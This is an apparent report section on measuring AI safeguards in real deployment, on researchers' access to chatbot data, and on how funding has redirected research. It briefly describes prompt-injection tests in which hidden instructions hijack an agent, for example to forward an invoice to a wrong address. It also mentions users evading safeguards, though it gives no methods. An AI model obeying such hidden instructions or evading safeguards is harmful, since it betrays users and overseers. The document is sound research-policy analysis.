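A filter's score can vary greatly with the type of threat. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's widely available filter. On one set of violations, the filter caught 85% while blocking 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, it caught only 54% while blocking 10% of harmless cases. Llama Guard was designed to detect harmful content, and an instruction to forward an invoice to the wrong address may contain nothing offensive.

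Scores can also mislead when harmful messages are much rarer in use than in the test. If a test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and a filter blocks 85% of the harmful ones and 9% of the harmless ones, about 90% of the messages it blocks are harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 live messages is harmful, a filter with the same rates would block 85 harmful messages and about 9,000 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so fewer than 1% of the messages it blocked would be harmful. The live figure might be higher if the harmless test messages were deliberately difficult, but a firm can't work out how much higher from the benchmark score alone.

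Safeguards for agents are harder to test because stopping an action also has drawbacks. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether a model correctly decides when to hold back an agent's action, such as deleting a file. According to the paper, existing tests of long tasks don't measure this well because a test that scores only completed work gives no credit for stopping, and a harmful action in a sandbox has no real consequences.

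The paper acknowledges that its own test also simplifies the problem, because a live agent may face such decisions many times in one session. If a safeguard judged each action correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 40% of sessions with 50 decisions.

Companies already automate these decisions. *SteerBench-Work* cites a report by Anthropic that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the actions it asks permission for. Anthropic now offers a classifier that can decide for the user, which it tested on internal data. A program that approved everything would agree with those users 93% of the time, so the important test is how the classifier handles the few actions that someone should have stopped.

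The most direct test of whether benchmark scores are useful would be to rank several safeguards on a benchmark, run them all on the same live traffic, and see whether the ranking stays the same. OpenAI made a related comparison when it checked its forecasts of a model's misbehaviour against real use. The forecasts' typical error was fairly small, probably in part because OpenAI drew the test inputs from real conversations. The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash is less encouraging about standard benchmarks. Ash had near-perfect scores on them, but clinicians found cases that its risk classifier had missed.

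## How access to data shapes what gets studied

Researchers need records of live traffic to find out whether a safeguard works on it, and companies hold almost all of those records. Missing data may stop some studies outright. The data researchers do have may also lead them to choose safe questions over better ones. This is the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to search where data already exist, even when better options lie elsewhere. The name comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

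### How a known result can stop a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen even when every researcher behaves sensibly. In the paper's model, researchers choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. They choose in turn and can see what others have picked. After each round, everyone learns the value of the chosen projects. Any number of researchers can work on the same project, and each gets its full value.

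Take five researchers and five projects. Each project is worth 0 with probability 0.5, 5 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.2, so an unknown project is worth 3.5 on average. Without data, the researchers lose nothing by each trying a different project, and the results will help them all in the second round. Each expects 3.5 from the first round. In the second, they all move to the best project anyone found. There is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that it is a top project and a 30% chance that it is a middling one, so the second round is worth

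0.67 × 10 + 0.30 × 5 = 8.2

and the two rounds together are worth 11.7.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 5. A researcher who works on it in both rounds earns 10. A researcher who tries an unknown project first expects to earn 3.5 in that round. In the second round, they have a 20% chance of staying on a top project and otherwise switch to the known one, so they expect to earn 6. Their expected total is only 9.5, so all five researchers choose the known project and nobody finds a top one.

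The choice is bad for the group because a discovery helps everyone. An explorer gives up 1.5 in the first round and expects to gain 1 in the second. The other four researchers would also expect to gain 1 each, which brings the group's gain to 5, but the explorer has no reason to count their share. If all five agreed to search the four unknown projects, each would expect about 11.5.

| What everyone knows at the start | Expected earnings per researcher | Chance of finding a top project |
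|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 11.1 | 59% |
| One project is worth 5 | 10 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | 20 | 100% |

Data can also help researchers. Revealing one project at random would raise expected earnings to 12.6, because that project would sometimes be a top one. Revealing the middling project does harm only if its value lies between about 4.4 and 6.2 in this example. Below that range, a researcher would rather explore. Above it, the researchers still all choose the known project, but they earn more than they would have expected to with no data.

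Competition weakens the effect. If only the first three researchers to choose a project could benefit from it, the other two would have to look elsewhere, and the chance of finding a top project in the first round would rise from zero to 36%. If only the first researcher could benefit, the chance would be 59%. Competition makes researchers search more widely here, although it made protein structures worse in Hill and Stein's study.

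### Gems and genes

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people in an online experiment. Groups of five chose among mountains that hid gems of low, medium or high value. Showing a group a medium gem at the start cut its payoff by about 5% and its chance of finding the best gem by 56%, compared with showing it nothing. Seeing the medium gem raised a group's first-round earnings by about €4.80 but lowered its second-round earnings by about €8.

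Participants herded less than the model predicts, since groups that saw a medium gem still explored 45% of the hidden mountains. When only three players could benefit from each mountain, the chance of finding the best gem fell by about 24 percentage points, though this estimate was less certain. When only one player could benefit, the early information did no harm.

They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. One example is Tangier disease, a rare disorder that leaves people with very little "good" cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between the disease and a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on that lead. The true cause was another gene, ABCA1, which researchers did not find until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early leads were weak, and scientists searched widely. They found the responsible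 gene in 1991, eight years before the Tangier gene, although the two diseases had received similar numbers of papers.

Hoelzemann and colleagues compared diseases using a database that scores each link between a gene and a disease by the strength of the evidence. They called a link low-value if it scored below the 60th percentile, medium-value up to the 90th, and a breakthrough above that. They report that, across 3,864 diseases, those whose best early lead was medium-value were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough after 2000 than those with only low-value leads, with an average delay of 2.8 years.

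Those headline figures are at the high end and match a version of the analysis limited to diseases with more than 25 papers. The main table in the 2025 revision covers more diseases and gives 11 points and 1.7 years. When the sample includes all diseases with more than 5 papers, the fall in breakthroughs is only 4 points and could be due to chance.

Such comparisons can't establish the cause on their own, because diseases with middling early leads may be harder to understand. The many human genes with a close counterpart in laboratory mice offer a way to test the cause. These genes are cheaper to study, and scientists reached them 2.6 years earlier on average, often for convenience, regardless of their promise for a particular disease. The share of these convenient genes that are middling happens to vary by disease (7 of 27 for Tangier disease, but 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome). If breakthroughs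 come later for diseases with more middling convenient genes, convenience is a likely cause.

The mouse comparison did find that breakthroughs were 60 percentage points less likely and came 16 years later. These estimates are too large to take as the size of the streetlight effect, partly because the comparison group includes diseases whose breakthrough came before 2000. A disease with many medium-value genes may also have fewer important ones to find. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, a medium-value early lead was associated with a delay of only 0.7 years, which could be due to chance.

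The evidence on the mechanism is more convincing. After scientists found a disease's first medium-value gene, the number of new genes they explored per paper fell by about 24% of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. The evidence on competition is weaker in genetics than in the laboratory. Breakthroughs fell by 17 points for diseases with few researchers and by 4 points for those with many, but the second estimate is very imprecise, and the delays were about equally long in both groups.

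### Applying the model to AI

One hypothesis is that the streetlight effect also steers AI safety research. The model's middling project might be a new filter tested on a public dataset, which will probably lead to a paper. Its unknown project might be a search for unnoticed failures in a hospital's chatbot, which could take a year and find nothing. If the search did find a serious failure, many other researchers could build on the result. Scientific credit is shared roughly as the model requires, since a team that comes second still gets most of the citations the winner gets.

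In the model, anyone can try any project, but in AI an outsider often can't even begin the study of the hospital's chatbot. Two problems could therefore explain the shortage of papers. Researchers may be free to look elsewhere but prefer what they already know, or they may lack access. Releasing a dataset helps with the second problem, but it could make the first one worse if everyone moves to the new dataset and stops looking for other evidence.

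### What companies know about their systems

Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of record that AI companies have and outsiders lack: users' interactions with the system, reports of safety incidents, the data used to shape the model's behaviour, and the results of internal tests. A company can also observe its safeguards in operation. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen messages as they arrive, slower classifiers that recheck anything suspicious, and monitors that search old logs for patterns the filters and classifiers missed. Company files on design changes and approvals can help explain why a failure happened.

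It matters for research on safeguards that all these records cover the same events. In the invented study of a retailer's chatbot, the researchers needed the conversations to find the wrong refund advice and the alert records to see what the alerts had missed. From the conversations alone, they would have learned that the chatbot was faulty but not that the safeguard had failed.

### What outsiders can obtain in 2026

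The most widely used source of released conversations is probably WildChat. The Allen Institute for AI built it by offering the public free chatbots and asking users to consent twice to the release of their conversations (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). The first version contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes several other datasets, including a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025 and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection of conversations from a demonstration chatbot and a site for comparing models.

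These datasets are large enough to reveal fairly rare problems. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in the first WildChat. But the users chose to try a free chatbot on a website for machine learning enthusiasts, and unusually many of them were very heavy users. They were also using OpenAI's models outside OpenAI's own app, so their conversations can't show how well the app's safeguards work.

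Newer data can be less reliable than older data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the later part of the larger version of WildChat, and much of that part was not real conversation, so it used only the data from before September 2024. The paper also analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but those logs can't be released, so other researchers can check its methods only on WildChat.

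For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had made public through shared links. The conversations run to October 2025, come from the products themselves, and keep features such as citations and visible reasoning. However, people choose which conversations to share, and they probably seldom share the ones that embarrassed or harmed them. The conversations are also mostly with ChatGPT, which accounts for 94,086 of the 129,584 in a version that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) downloaded in August 2026, while Claude accounts for only 911.

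Users can download their own chatbot records and donate them to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained the histories of 300 people, who used their right under European data protection law to request them from OpenAI. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, going back to each person's first use of ChatGPT. These histories are much better than scattered conversations for studying harms that build up slowly in one person, such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

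The main worry with donated data is that people who volunteer it may differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of the companion app Character.AI donated their chats. Long-standing users and people who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users and those with higher well-being were less likely to. A study of dependence could therefore miss many of the intensive users it most needs to include. The researchers used a statistical correction, which helps only if they modelled the decision to donate correctly.

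People who agree to share their data are sometimes similar to those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) asked 767 people who had already supplied their ChatGPT histories to also share their records from Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. The 425 who agreed used ChatGPT almost exactly as much as the 342 who didn't. But everyone in this comparison had already agreed to share data once, so it is weak evidence about people who never would.

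Donated files also lack the company's internal records. The ChatGPT files in *Bowling with ChatGPT* could include conversations, uploaded files and the user's ratings of answers, but they did not include the outputs of OpenAI's safety classifiers or records of its staff's actions.

Incident databases contain failures that conversation datasets may miss, including ones involving cars, cameras and other products that aren't chatbots. They depend mostly on news reports and public submissions, so they miss harm that nobody noticed. Sidhu and colleagues add that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes but has not applied any of them to all its entries. There is no agreed rule for whether to count a failure that recurs in many places as one incident or many, which makes it hard to compare how common different failures are.

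New laws will produce better incident reports, but researchers may not see them. The EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, and California generally allows 15 days for the incidents its law covers. These reports go to public authorities, and unless the authorities publish them in some detail, outsiders will still depend on the news.

**Company summaries and supervised access.** Companies publish analyses of their own data, which are recent and cover real products, but the companies choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes an experiment in letting outsiders choose them. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations.

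The researchers wrote questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?", and Claude answered them for each conversation. Anthropic's tool then grouped similar answers and returned a description of each group with its size. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people brought Claude consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

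Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) acknowledges the tool's weaknesses. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no "nothing" option, Claude will find a fault every time. Researchers could test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford data because its wording had probably produced misleading descriptions.

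Research on safeguards would face further limits. The experiment left out business customers and developers who build on Claude, so a bank's assistant would not appear in it. The tool also drops any group with too few conversations or users. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would occur two or three times in a sample of 250,000, and the tool would very likely drop it. Anthropic also withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. These withheld or edited groups covered only 3 to 4% of conversations in each study, but they are the ones a researcher testing the safeguards would most want to see.

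European law may soon give researchers another way to get data. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission now treats ChatGPT as a search engine for the purposes of the Digital Services Act. No AI chatbot had received this classification before. According to Search Engine Journal, the designation of August 31, 2026 requires OpenAI to give approved researchers access to data for studying certain large-scale risks. Vermeulen notes in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the new duties begin in January 2027. It isn't yet clear how far this access will extend to private conversations or records of blocked messages.

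| Source | What outsiders can study | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Released conversations | Large numbers of full conversations, the latest from October 2025 | Typical users, recent models, and records of the companies' safeguards |
| Donated histories | One person's use over months or years | People who won't volunteer, and the company's own safety records |
| Incident databases | Publicly known failures of many kinds of AI | Systematic records of near misses, unnoticed harm, and how often people used the system |
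| Company summaries and supervised access | Recent patterns in the real product | The conversations themselves, rare failures and, in Anthropic's experiment, business use |

### Privacy and security limits

Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep such records to themselves, but privacy would be a good reason to limit access even without those. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they don't expect strangers to read what they wrote. Consent solves only part of the problem, because a user can agree to share a conversation about a friend's depression when the friend hasn't agreed.

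Removing names is not enough either. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) showed that AI systems can infer facts about donors from chat histories with identifying details removed. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) told its participants that some risk of exposure would remain, and edited the messages it quoted to remove clues such as where a person lived. Such precautions are harder to take with a million conversations, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it.

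Summaries are safer, though they can still leak information. If a table covers 100 conversations and reports that 70 showed low frustration and 29 medium, anyone can work out that one showed high frustration, even if the company has hidden that row. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify people from the data in its experiment. They identified no one, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. This is encouraging, but the data will stay public for years, much longer than the test lasted.

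In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group, which will protect people's privacy better but also hide more of the rare failures. This conflict is hard to avoid with published summaries, because a failure that affects very few people is valuable evidence about a safeguard precisely because it is rare, and its rarity also means it might identify someone.

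Security creates a similar conflict, because a detailed account of how users got past a filter would help attackers as well as researchers. This justifies withholding working attack methods from the public. It is a weaker reason for withholding how often attacks succeed, since that number helps attackers much less.

### Missing data or lack of interest

Researchers have made heavy use of WildChat, which suggests that many would study real use if they had the data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examined 100,000 of its conversations for failures, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) used it to study how people learn to phrase their requests. But WildChat's popularity also fits the streetlight effect, because studies of it continue to appear even though its users and models have become steadily less representative.

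Other evidence suggests that access alone would not be enough. Companies have all the data they need, but Strauss and colleagues found that high-risk areas of deployment made up no larger a share of company papers than of university papers. Companies could be studying these areas without publishing the results. The three groups in Anthropic's experiment studied collaboration, users' feelings and productivity, and none set out to measure how well a safeguard worked. That may be because Anthropic chose groups with expertise it lacked, and because its tool is poorly suited to finding individual failures.

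An easy first step would be to count requests. Anthropic has invited researchers to describe studies they can't do today, and it could publish how many replied and how many wanted to study safeguards. The count would probably overstate demand, since filling in a form takes much less effort than a year of research.

A lottery would be far more informative. Suppose 200 qualified researchers apply for access and a company has room for 50, whom it picks at random. If 30% of the winners and 10% of the others publish a deployment study within two years, access made the difference for about a fifth of the winners. If the figures are 12% and 10%, missing data probably wasn't the main obstacle. The lottery would leave out researchers who never applied, so a second trial could take a group of researchers who now publish on training and offer access to a random half. If few of them accepted, the field's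 problem would be lack of interest or the difficulty of changing topic.

The new European rules offer a way to study the effect of data access without a lottery. From January 2027, researchers could compare how many deployment studies cover ChatGPT and how many cover chatbots outside the rules, before and after access begins. They should count the range of products and harms studied as well as the number of papers, much as Hoelzemann and colleagues counted new genes. If studies of ChatGPT multiplied while studies of chatbots in banks and hospitals declined, the new data would have drawn researchers toward the product with accessible data and away from the others.

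## Funding and public pressure as ways to shift research

Better access to data may change little if researchers prefer to stay with the topics they know. Someone who moves from training methods to monitoring has to learn a new literature and find new collaborators, and will probably publish less for a year or two. A funder who wants to shift research has to compensate researchers for these losses or find people who would lose little by switching.

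### What it costs to move a scientist

The best estimate of switching costs comes from biomedicine. Most applicants for NIH grants enter open competitions, where they propose their own topics. NIH also issues targeted calls, each with a *set-aside*, money reserved for a named topic such as new technologies for studying microbes in the human body. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) examined which scientists applied to which calls. If scientists pass up generous calls on unfamiliar topics and apply to smaller ones close to their own work, the difference in money shows how much they value staying on familiar topics.

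Myers measured closeness with an algorithm that compares a call's text with a scientist's past papers and gives a high score when both make frequent use of the same rare terms. He then modelled the decision to apply:

chance of applying = F(closeness) + G(money on offer) + δ × expected rivals + other features of the call and the scientist

The equation includes rivals because a generous call attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning. Myers couldn't observe how many rivals each scientist expected, so he estimated the number. He predicted every scientist's chance of applying from their closeness to the topic and the features of the call, then, for each scientist, added up the chances of all the others.

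The data contain over 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call, and the average chance of applying was 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of the model, raising the money on offer by one standard deviation (a typical difference between calls) increased that chance by about 4 in 10,000. Raising the similarity between the scientist's work and the call by one standard deviation increased it by about 17 in 10,000. Most of the effect of similarity comes from the few scientists whose work nearly matches the call. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

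Myers concluded that scientists would need about four times as much expected grant money to take on a project one standard deviation further from their past work. The abstract of an early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the difference at an extra $1 million a year. That is a lot of money for a small change of topic. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and next testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV.

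The fourfold figure may overstate the cost of switching topics. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what NIH funds, and scientists may have left those gaps because they find the topics unappealing. Part of the extra money would then compensate them for working on an unappealing topic rather than for switching. A funder of monitoring research might have to pay for both.

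Targeted calls may still more than make up for their extra cost. Myers also estimated how much research the grants produced and found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted ones. In the early draft, however, Myers judged the costs and benefits of targeted and open grants to be about equal, so this advantage is less certain than the switching cost. With the fullest set of controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals where scientists published by about 7%.

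Suppose an AI funder has $12 million a year, and researchers whose work is already close to monitoring would study it for $300,000 each. The funder could support 40 of them. If Myers's figure applied, the same money would support only 10 researchers whose work was one standard deviation further away. Recruiting from nearby fields such as security and software reliability therefore looks like much better value than recruiting specialists in training methods. However, some of the 40 might have studied monitoring anyway, and the funder would gain nothing new by paying them.

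The true figure for machine learning could well be lower. A piece of biomedical lab equipment often costs over $100,000, while a researcher who switches to studying chatbot logs mostly needs computing power and access to them.

Changing the size or length of grants seems to have little effect on what researchers do with them. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at major US research institutions how they would use a hypothetical grant, and varied its size and length at random. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Realistic changes in size or length, of about 15 to 30%, altered the chance of choosing a given strategy, such as pursuing projects less related to current work, by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

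Myers and Tham think the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for how the recipients do research. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that HHMI's scientists changed their topics more than similar scientists with NIH grants. But HHMI's appointments differ from NIH grants in several ways at once, and Myers and Tham surveyed professors, who may not do what they say they would.

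### Who moved when deep learning took over

Machine learning researchers have changed direction in large numbers before without needing a targeted funding call. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, when neural networks were still unpopular. For each year up to 2022, they scored how similar each researcher's new papers at the two conferences were to that person's earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

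The most productive researchers changed their research least. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a similarity score about 3 points higher. Members of large, long-standing teams also stayed closer to their old work, and both groups had more to lose by changing direction. After 2013, a score 10 points lower was associated with about 0.28 fewer papers a year, though those papers ranked 1.8 percentile points higher for citations.

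Researchers who moved published less throughout the period, while their advantage in citations was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and grew only afterwards. Anyone looking for a job in 2015 would have seen that movers published less and had almost no advantage in citations.

These findings are associations, and the researchers who moved furthest from their old work may have had skills that suited deep learning. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar records, those who stayed closer to their old work published 0.84 more papers a year. The citation difference shrank to about one percentile point and could be due to chance. Many of the original researchers stopped publishing at the two conferences, but adjusting for this did not weaken the main result.

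Deep learning attracted researchers because the field began to reward work on it more. Deployment-time safety has had no comparable breakthrough, so researchers who move to it publish fewer papers at first and have less reason to expect more citations later. Grants could make up for some of that loss. They would probably be more effective at attracting researchers who have published less on their current topic than at attracting its leading figures.

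### Safety research in the US nanotechnology programme

Three earlier efforts show what happened when funders or the public pushed research towards safety or social questions. For each, it helps to ask what people did, what changed, what the change can be compared with, and whether it lasted.

Nanotechnology, which works with materials about 1 to 100 nanometres across, resembled AI in that companies were selling products that used it, such as sunscreens, while researchers still knew little about the risks. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates federal research on it but has no research budget of its own, so each agency decides how much to spend on safety.

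The agencies' reported spending on environmental, health and safety research rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, roughly doubling after inflation, according to *Nanotechnology* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. Safety research's share of the programme's total spending rose from about 3% to about 5%.

Some of the reported increase came from adding agencies to the count. The published totals did not include the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission until 2009. By 2010 the two agencies together were spending nearly $6 million, equal to about a ninth of the increase.

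The auditors also checked what the agencies counted as safety research, and judged that 22 of the 119 projects reported for 2006 (18%) did not belong. For 2010, they could not tell whether 43 of 236 projects (also 18%) were mainly about risks. Some of the 43 concerned nanotechnology's environmental benefits, such as cleaning up pollution or detecting dangerous chemicals. Nearly half of the 43 came from the National Science Foundation, which counted any project with some relevance to safety. Leaving out all 43 would reduce safety's share of the programme in 2010 from about 5% to 4%.

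If a similar share of spending was mislabelled in both years, the totals overstate how much the agencies spent on safety research but not how fast that spending grew. If doubtful projects received 17% of the money in both years, as they did in 2010, spending on genuine safety research rose 2.4-fold before adjusting for inflation. This is only a rough check, because the two audits covered different agencies and used slightly different tests, but most of the growth looks real.

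The cause of the change in spending is less clear. Early animal studies had raised concerns about carbon nanotubes, and Congress was taking an interest, but we can't tell these influences apart from the spending figures alone.

The growth did not last. The White House's National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives the latest figures:

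| Fiscal year | Safety research | Whole programme | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $38 million | about $1.3 billion | 3% |
| 2010 | $90 million | $1.9 billion | 5% |
| 2024 | $54 million | $2.2 billion | 2.4% |
| 2026 (requested) | $15.5 million | $1.4 billion | 1.1% |

The two later rows use a newer category called "responsible development", so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The 2026 request uses the same category as 2024, so those two years can be compared. The request, which Congress can change, would cut the whole programme by 36% and responsible development by 71%. It includes nothing for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, whose nanotechnology research all falls into that category.

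Poor records made the research harder to defend. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) asked the White House science office for clearer rules on what to count as safety research, but the office never issued them. In 2012 GAO asked for targets and an estimate of what the necessary research would cost. GAO reports that neither existed by 2016. Without them, nobody could show that $90 million was too little or that a cut would leave important work undone.

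### Patient safety after *To Err Is Human*

In November 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Leape and Berwick (2005) recall in *Five Years After To Err Is Human* that the health system had barely discussed patient safety before then. Afterwards journalists and health care leaders discussed it often, and the federal government began to provide $50 million a year for research.

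Because the publicity came before most of the money, this case helps to separate their effects. Researchers compared medical publications and federal research awards in the five years before and after *To Err Is Human*. Before the report, publications were already growing by an estimated 3% a quarter and awards by an estimated 62% a year. Extending those rates gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the report.

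| Patient safety's share | Five years before | If earlier growth had continued | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All publications, per 100,000 medical publications | 59 | about 107 | 164 |
| Original research, per 100,000 medical publications | 24 | about 43 | 41 |
| Research awards, per 100,000 federal biomedical awards | 5 | about 56 | 141 |

Total publications rose well above the earlier trend, but original research did not over the full five years. About five-sixths of the increase came from editorials, letters, reviews, news and other articles without new research. The rate of original research fell by 21% just after *To Err Is Human* appeared, then grew by 5% a quarter instead of 3%. At that pace, it would have returned to the old trend after about three years and risen above it by the end of the period.

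Awards rose from three or four a year to more than 100. The projected figure of 56 is little more than a guess because there were so few awards at the start, but the timing is informative. The number of awards followed its earlier trend until the 2001 fiscal year, when it jumped almost sevenfold. Publicity seems to have produced commentary almost immediately, but new research only once grants were available.

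Researchers' interest also moved from finding someone to blame towards finding out why errors happen. Before 1999 the most common subject of patient safety articles was malpractice, and afterwards it was the culture of health care organisations.

The comparison did not include a similar topic without a famous report, so other events may have contributed. For example, a prominent British report on medical errors came out in June 2000.

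*Leveraging Patient Safety Research* (Liang, Miao and colleagues, 2019) extended the record to 2014. In its model, the number of US grants rose to 3.6 times its previous level after *To Err Is Human* and then grew by about 4% a year. It rose 17% in 2009, when an economic stimulus law gave NIH extra money, and then fell by roughly 1% a year. The increase therefore lasted at least 15 years, much longer than the one in nanotechnology.

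The measured effect depends heavily on the search method, as do counts of AI papers. Liang and colleagues, who used different search terms from the earlier comparison, found that publications jumped by only 12% when *To Err Is Human* appeared, rather than 64%.

Liang and colleagues also estimated the delay between grants and papers, which a funder could use to decide how long to wait before judging a programme. They reported three years because they chose the delay with the highest score on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of statistical fit for which lower scores are normally better. Choosing the lowest score would give a delay of one year.

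Interest in *To Err Is Human* has also lasted. *20 years after To Err Is Human* found that 20,494 documents cited the report from 2000 to 2019, on a widening range of topics. None of these counts measures whether patients became safer.

### A fixed share in the Human Genome Project

Patient safety grants depended on the government's continued interest, but the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, protected its social research with a rule. From 1990 its US funders set aside part of their budgets for ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers might use genetic tests against their customers. The share began at about 3%. NIH later raised it to 5%, and Congress wrote that figure into law.

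The set-aside continued after the project finished in 2003, and NIH's genome institute still funds this kind of research. Its effect on what scientists did is harder to judge. Much of the money went to ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, so it did more to build a new field alongside genetics than to move geneticists to a new topic. There was also no similar project without a set-aside for comparison, and some of the studies might have found other funding.

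If nanotechnology safety research had received a fixed 5% of the programme's budget, it would have had $112 million in 2024 instead of $54 million, and the 2026 request would have included $72 million for it instead of $15.5 million. A fixed share protects a topic when interest fades, although its funding still shrinks if the whole budget does.

The disadvantage of a fixed share is that it stays the same even though further studies may become less valuable once researchers have answered the main questions. A quota also gives agencies a reason to label doubtful projects as safety research, as happened in nanotechnology even without a quota.

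Funding set aside for deployment-time safety would need a careful definition. If it covered every paper on filters, a funder could spend all the money on tests with public datasets and never support a study of a system in use. Reserving the money for research that uses evidence from real deployments would prevent this, but the funder might struggle to spend it unless companies also gave researchers access to those deployments.

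### What AI safety's growth says about funding

AI safety has already made the kind of shift that advocates of deployment research want. In the conference tracker, AI safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, and 8.3% in 2026.

The tracker also looked for papers supported by a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the safety work of large AI companies. It searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for these names and used a language model to check the matches.

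| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers with full text available | 9 | 954 |
| Linked to a listed organisation or funder | 5 (56%) | 150 (16%) |
| No link found | 4 | 804 |

Papers linked to the listed organisations increased 30-fold, while papers without a link increased about 200-fold and accounted for 85% of the growth. The tracker's makers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this result. Without the 150 linked papers, safety would still have made up about 7% of accepted papers in 2026. Direct support from these organisations therefore can't explain most of the growth.

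These funders' money may still have mattered a great deal. A grant in 2019 could have paid for a paper that opened up a new problem, or trained a student who now publishes without support. The tracker would show no link in either case, nor for a paper funded by a general science agency that is not on the list, so a paper without a link may still have had a grant.

But the 150 linked papers could also overstate the funders' influence. Myers found that scientists mostly apply for grants close to their existing work, so some of the supported researchers would probably have written about safety anyway. Acknowledgements don't show whether a grant made a paper possible or merely helped.

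The timing doesn't settle the question either. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, shortly before the steepest rise, and gave researchers both a reason to worry about safety and widely used systems to study. Open Philanthropy, a large US foundation, was credited in 120 papers, and the next most frequent philanthropic funder in 10. With so little variety among funders to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of one funder's decisions from everything else that happened in the same years.

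Funders of deployment research may learn more from the contrast with patient safety. Publicity about medical errors led mostly to commentary until grants became available, but AI safety gained hundreds of research papers with no visible link to a safety funder. One likely reason is that many AI safety experiments are cheap, while an audit of a live medical chatbot is closer in cost to hospital research. Growing concern about AI could therefore keep leading to papers on training and red-teaming without much help from funders, but studies of real use would still need money reserved for them.

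The tracker's published totals don't divide the linked papers by topic, so they can't show whether safety funders have favoured deployment-time work so far. Its data on individual papers are public, so anyone could check how many of the 252 papers on safeguards and monitoring these funders supported.

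## Data, tools and recognition as ways to shift research

Grants pay researchers to change topic. Funders, companies and conferences can also make a topic easier to study, or give researchers more credit for studying it. There is better evidence on making a topic easier to study than on giving more credit, because access to some research materials has sometimes changed suddenly while access to similar ones stayed the same. Economists can compare the two groups of materials almost as they would in an experiment.

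### Four changes in access

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of making genetically engineered mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use the mice needed costly licences and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 NIH signed agreements with DuPont that reduced these requirements to a one-page form and a small fee (American Economic Association, *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?*, 2016).

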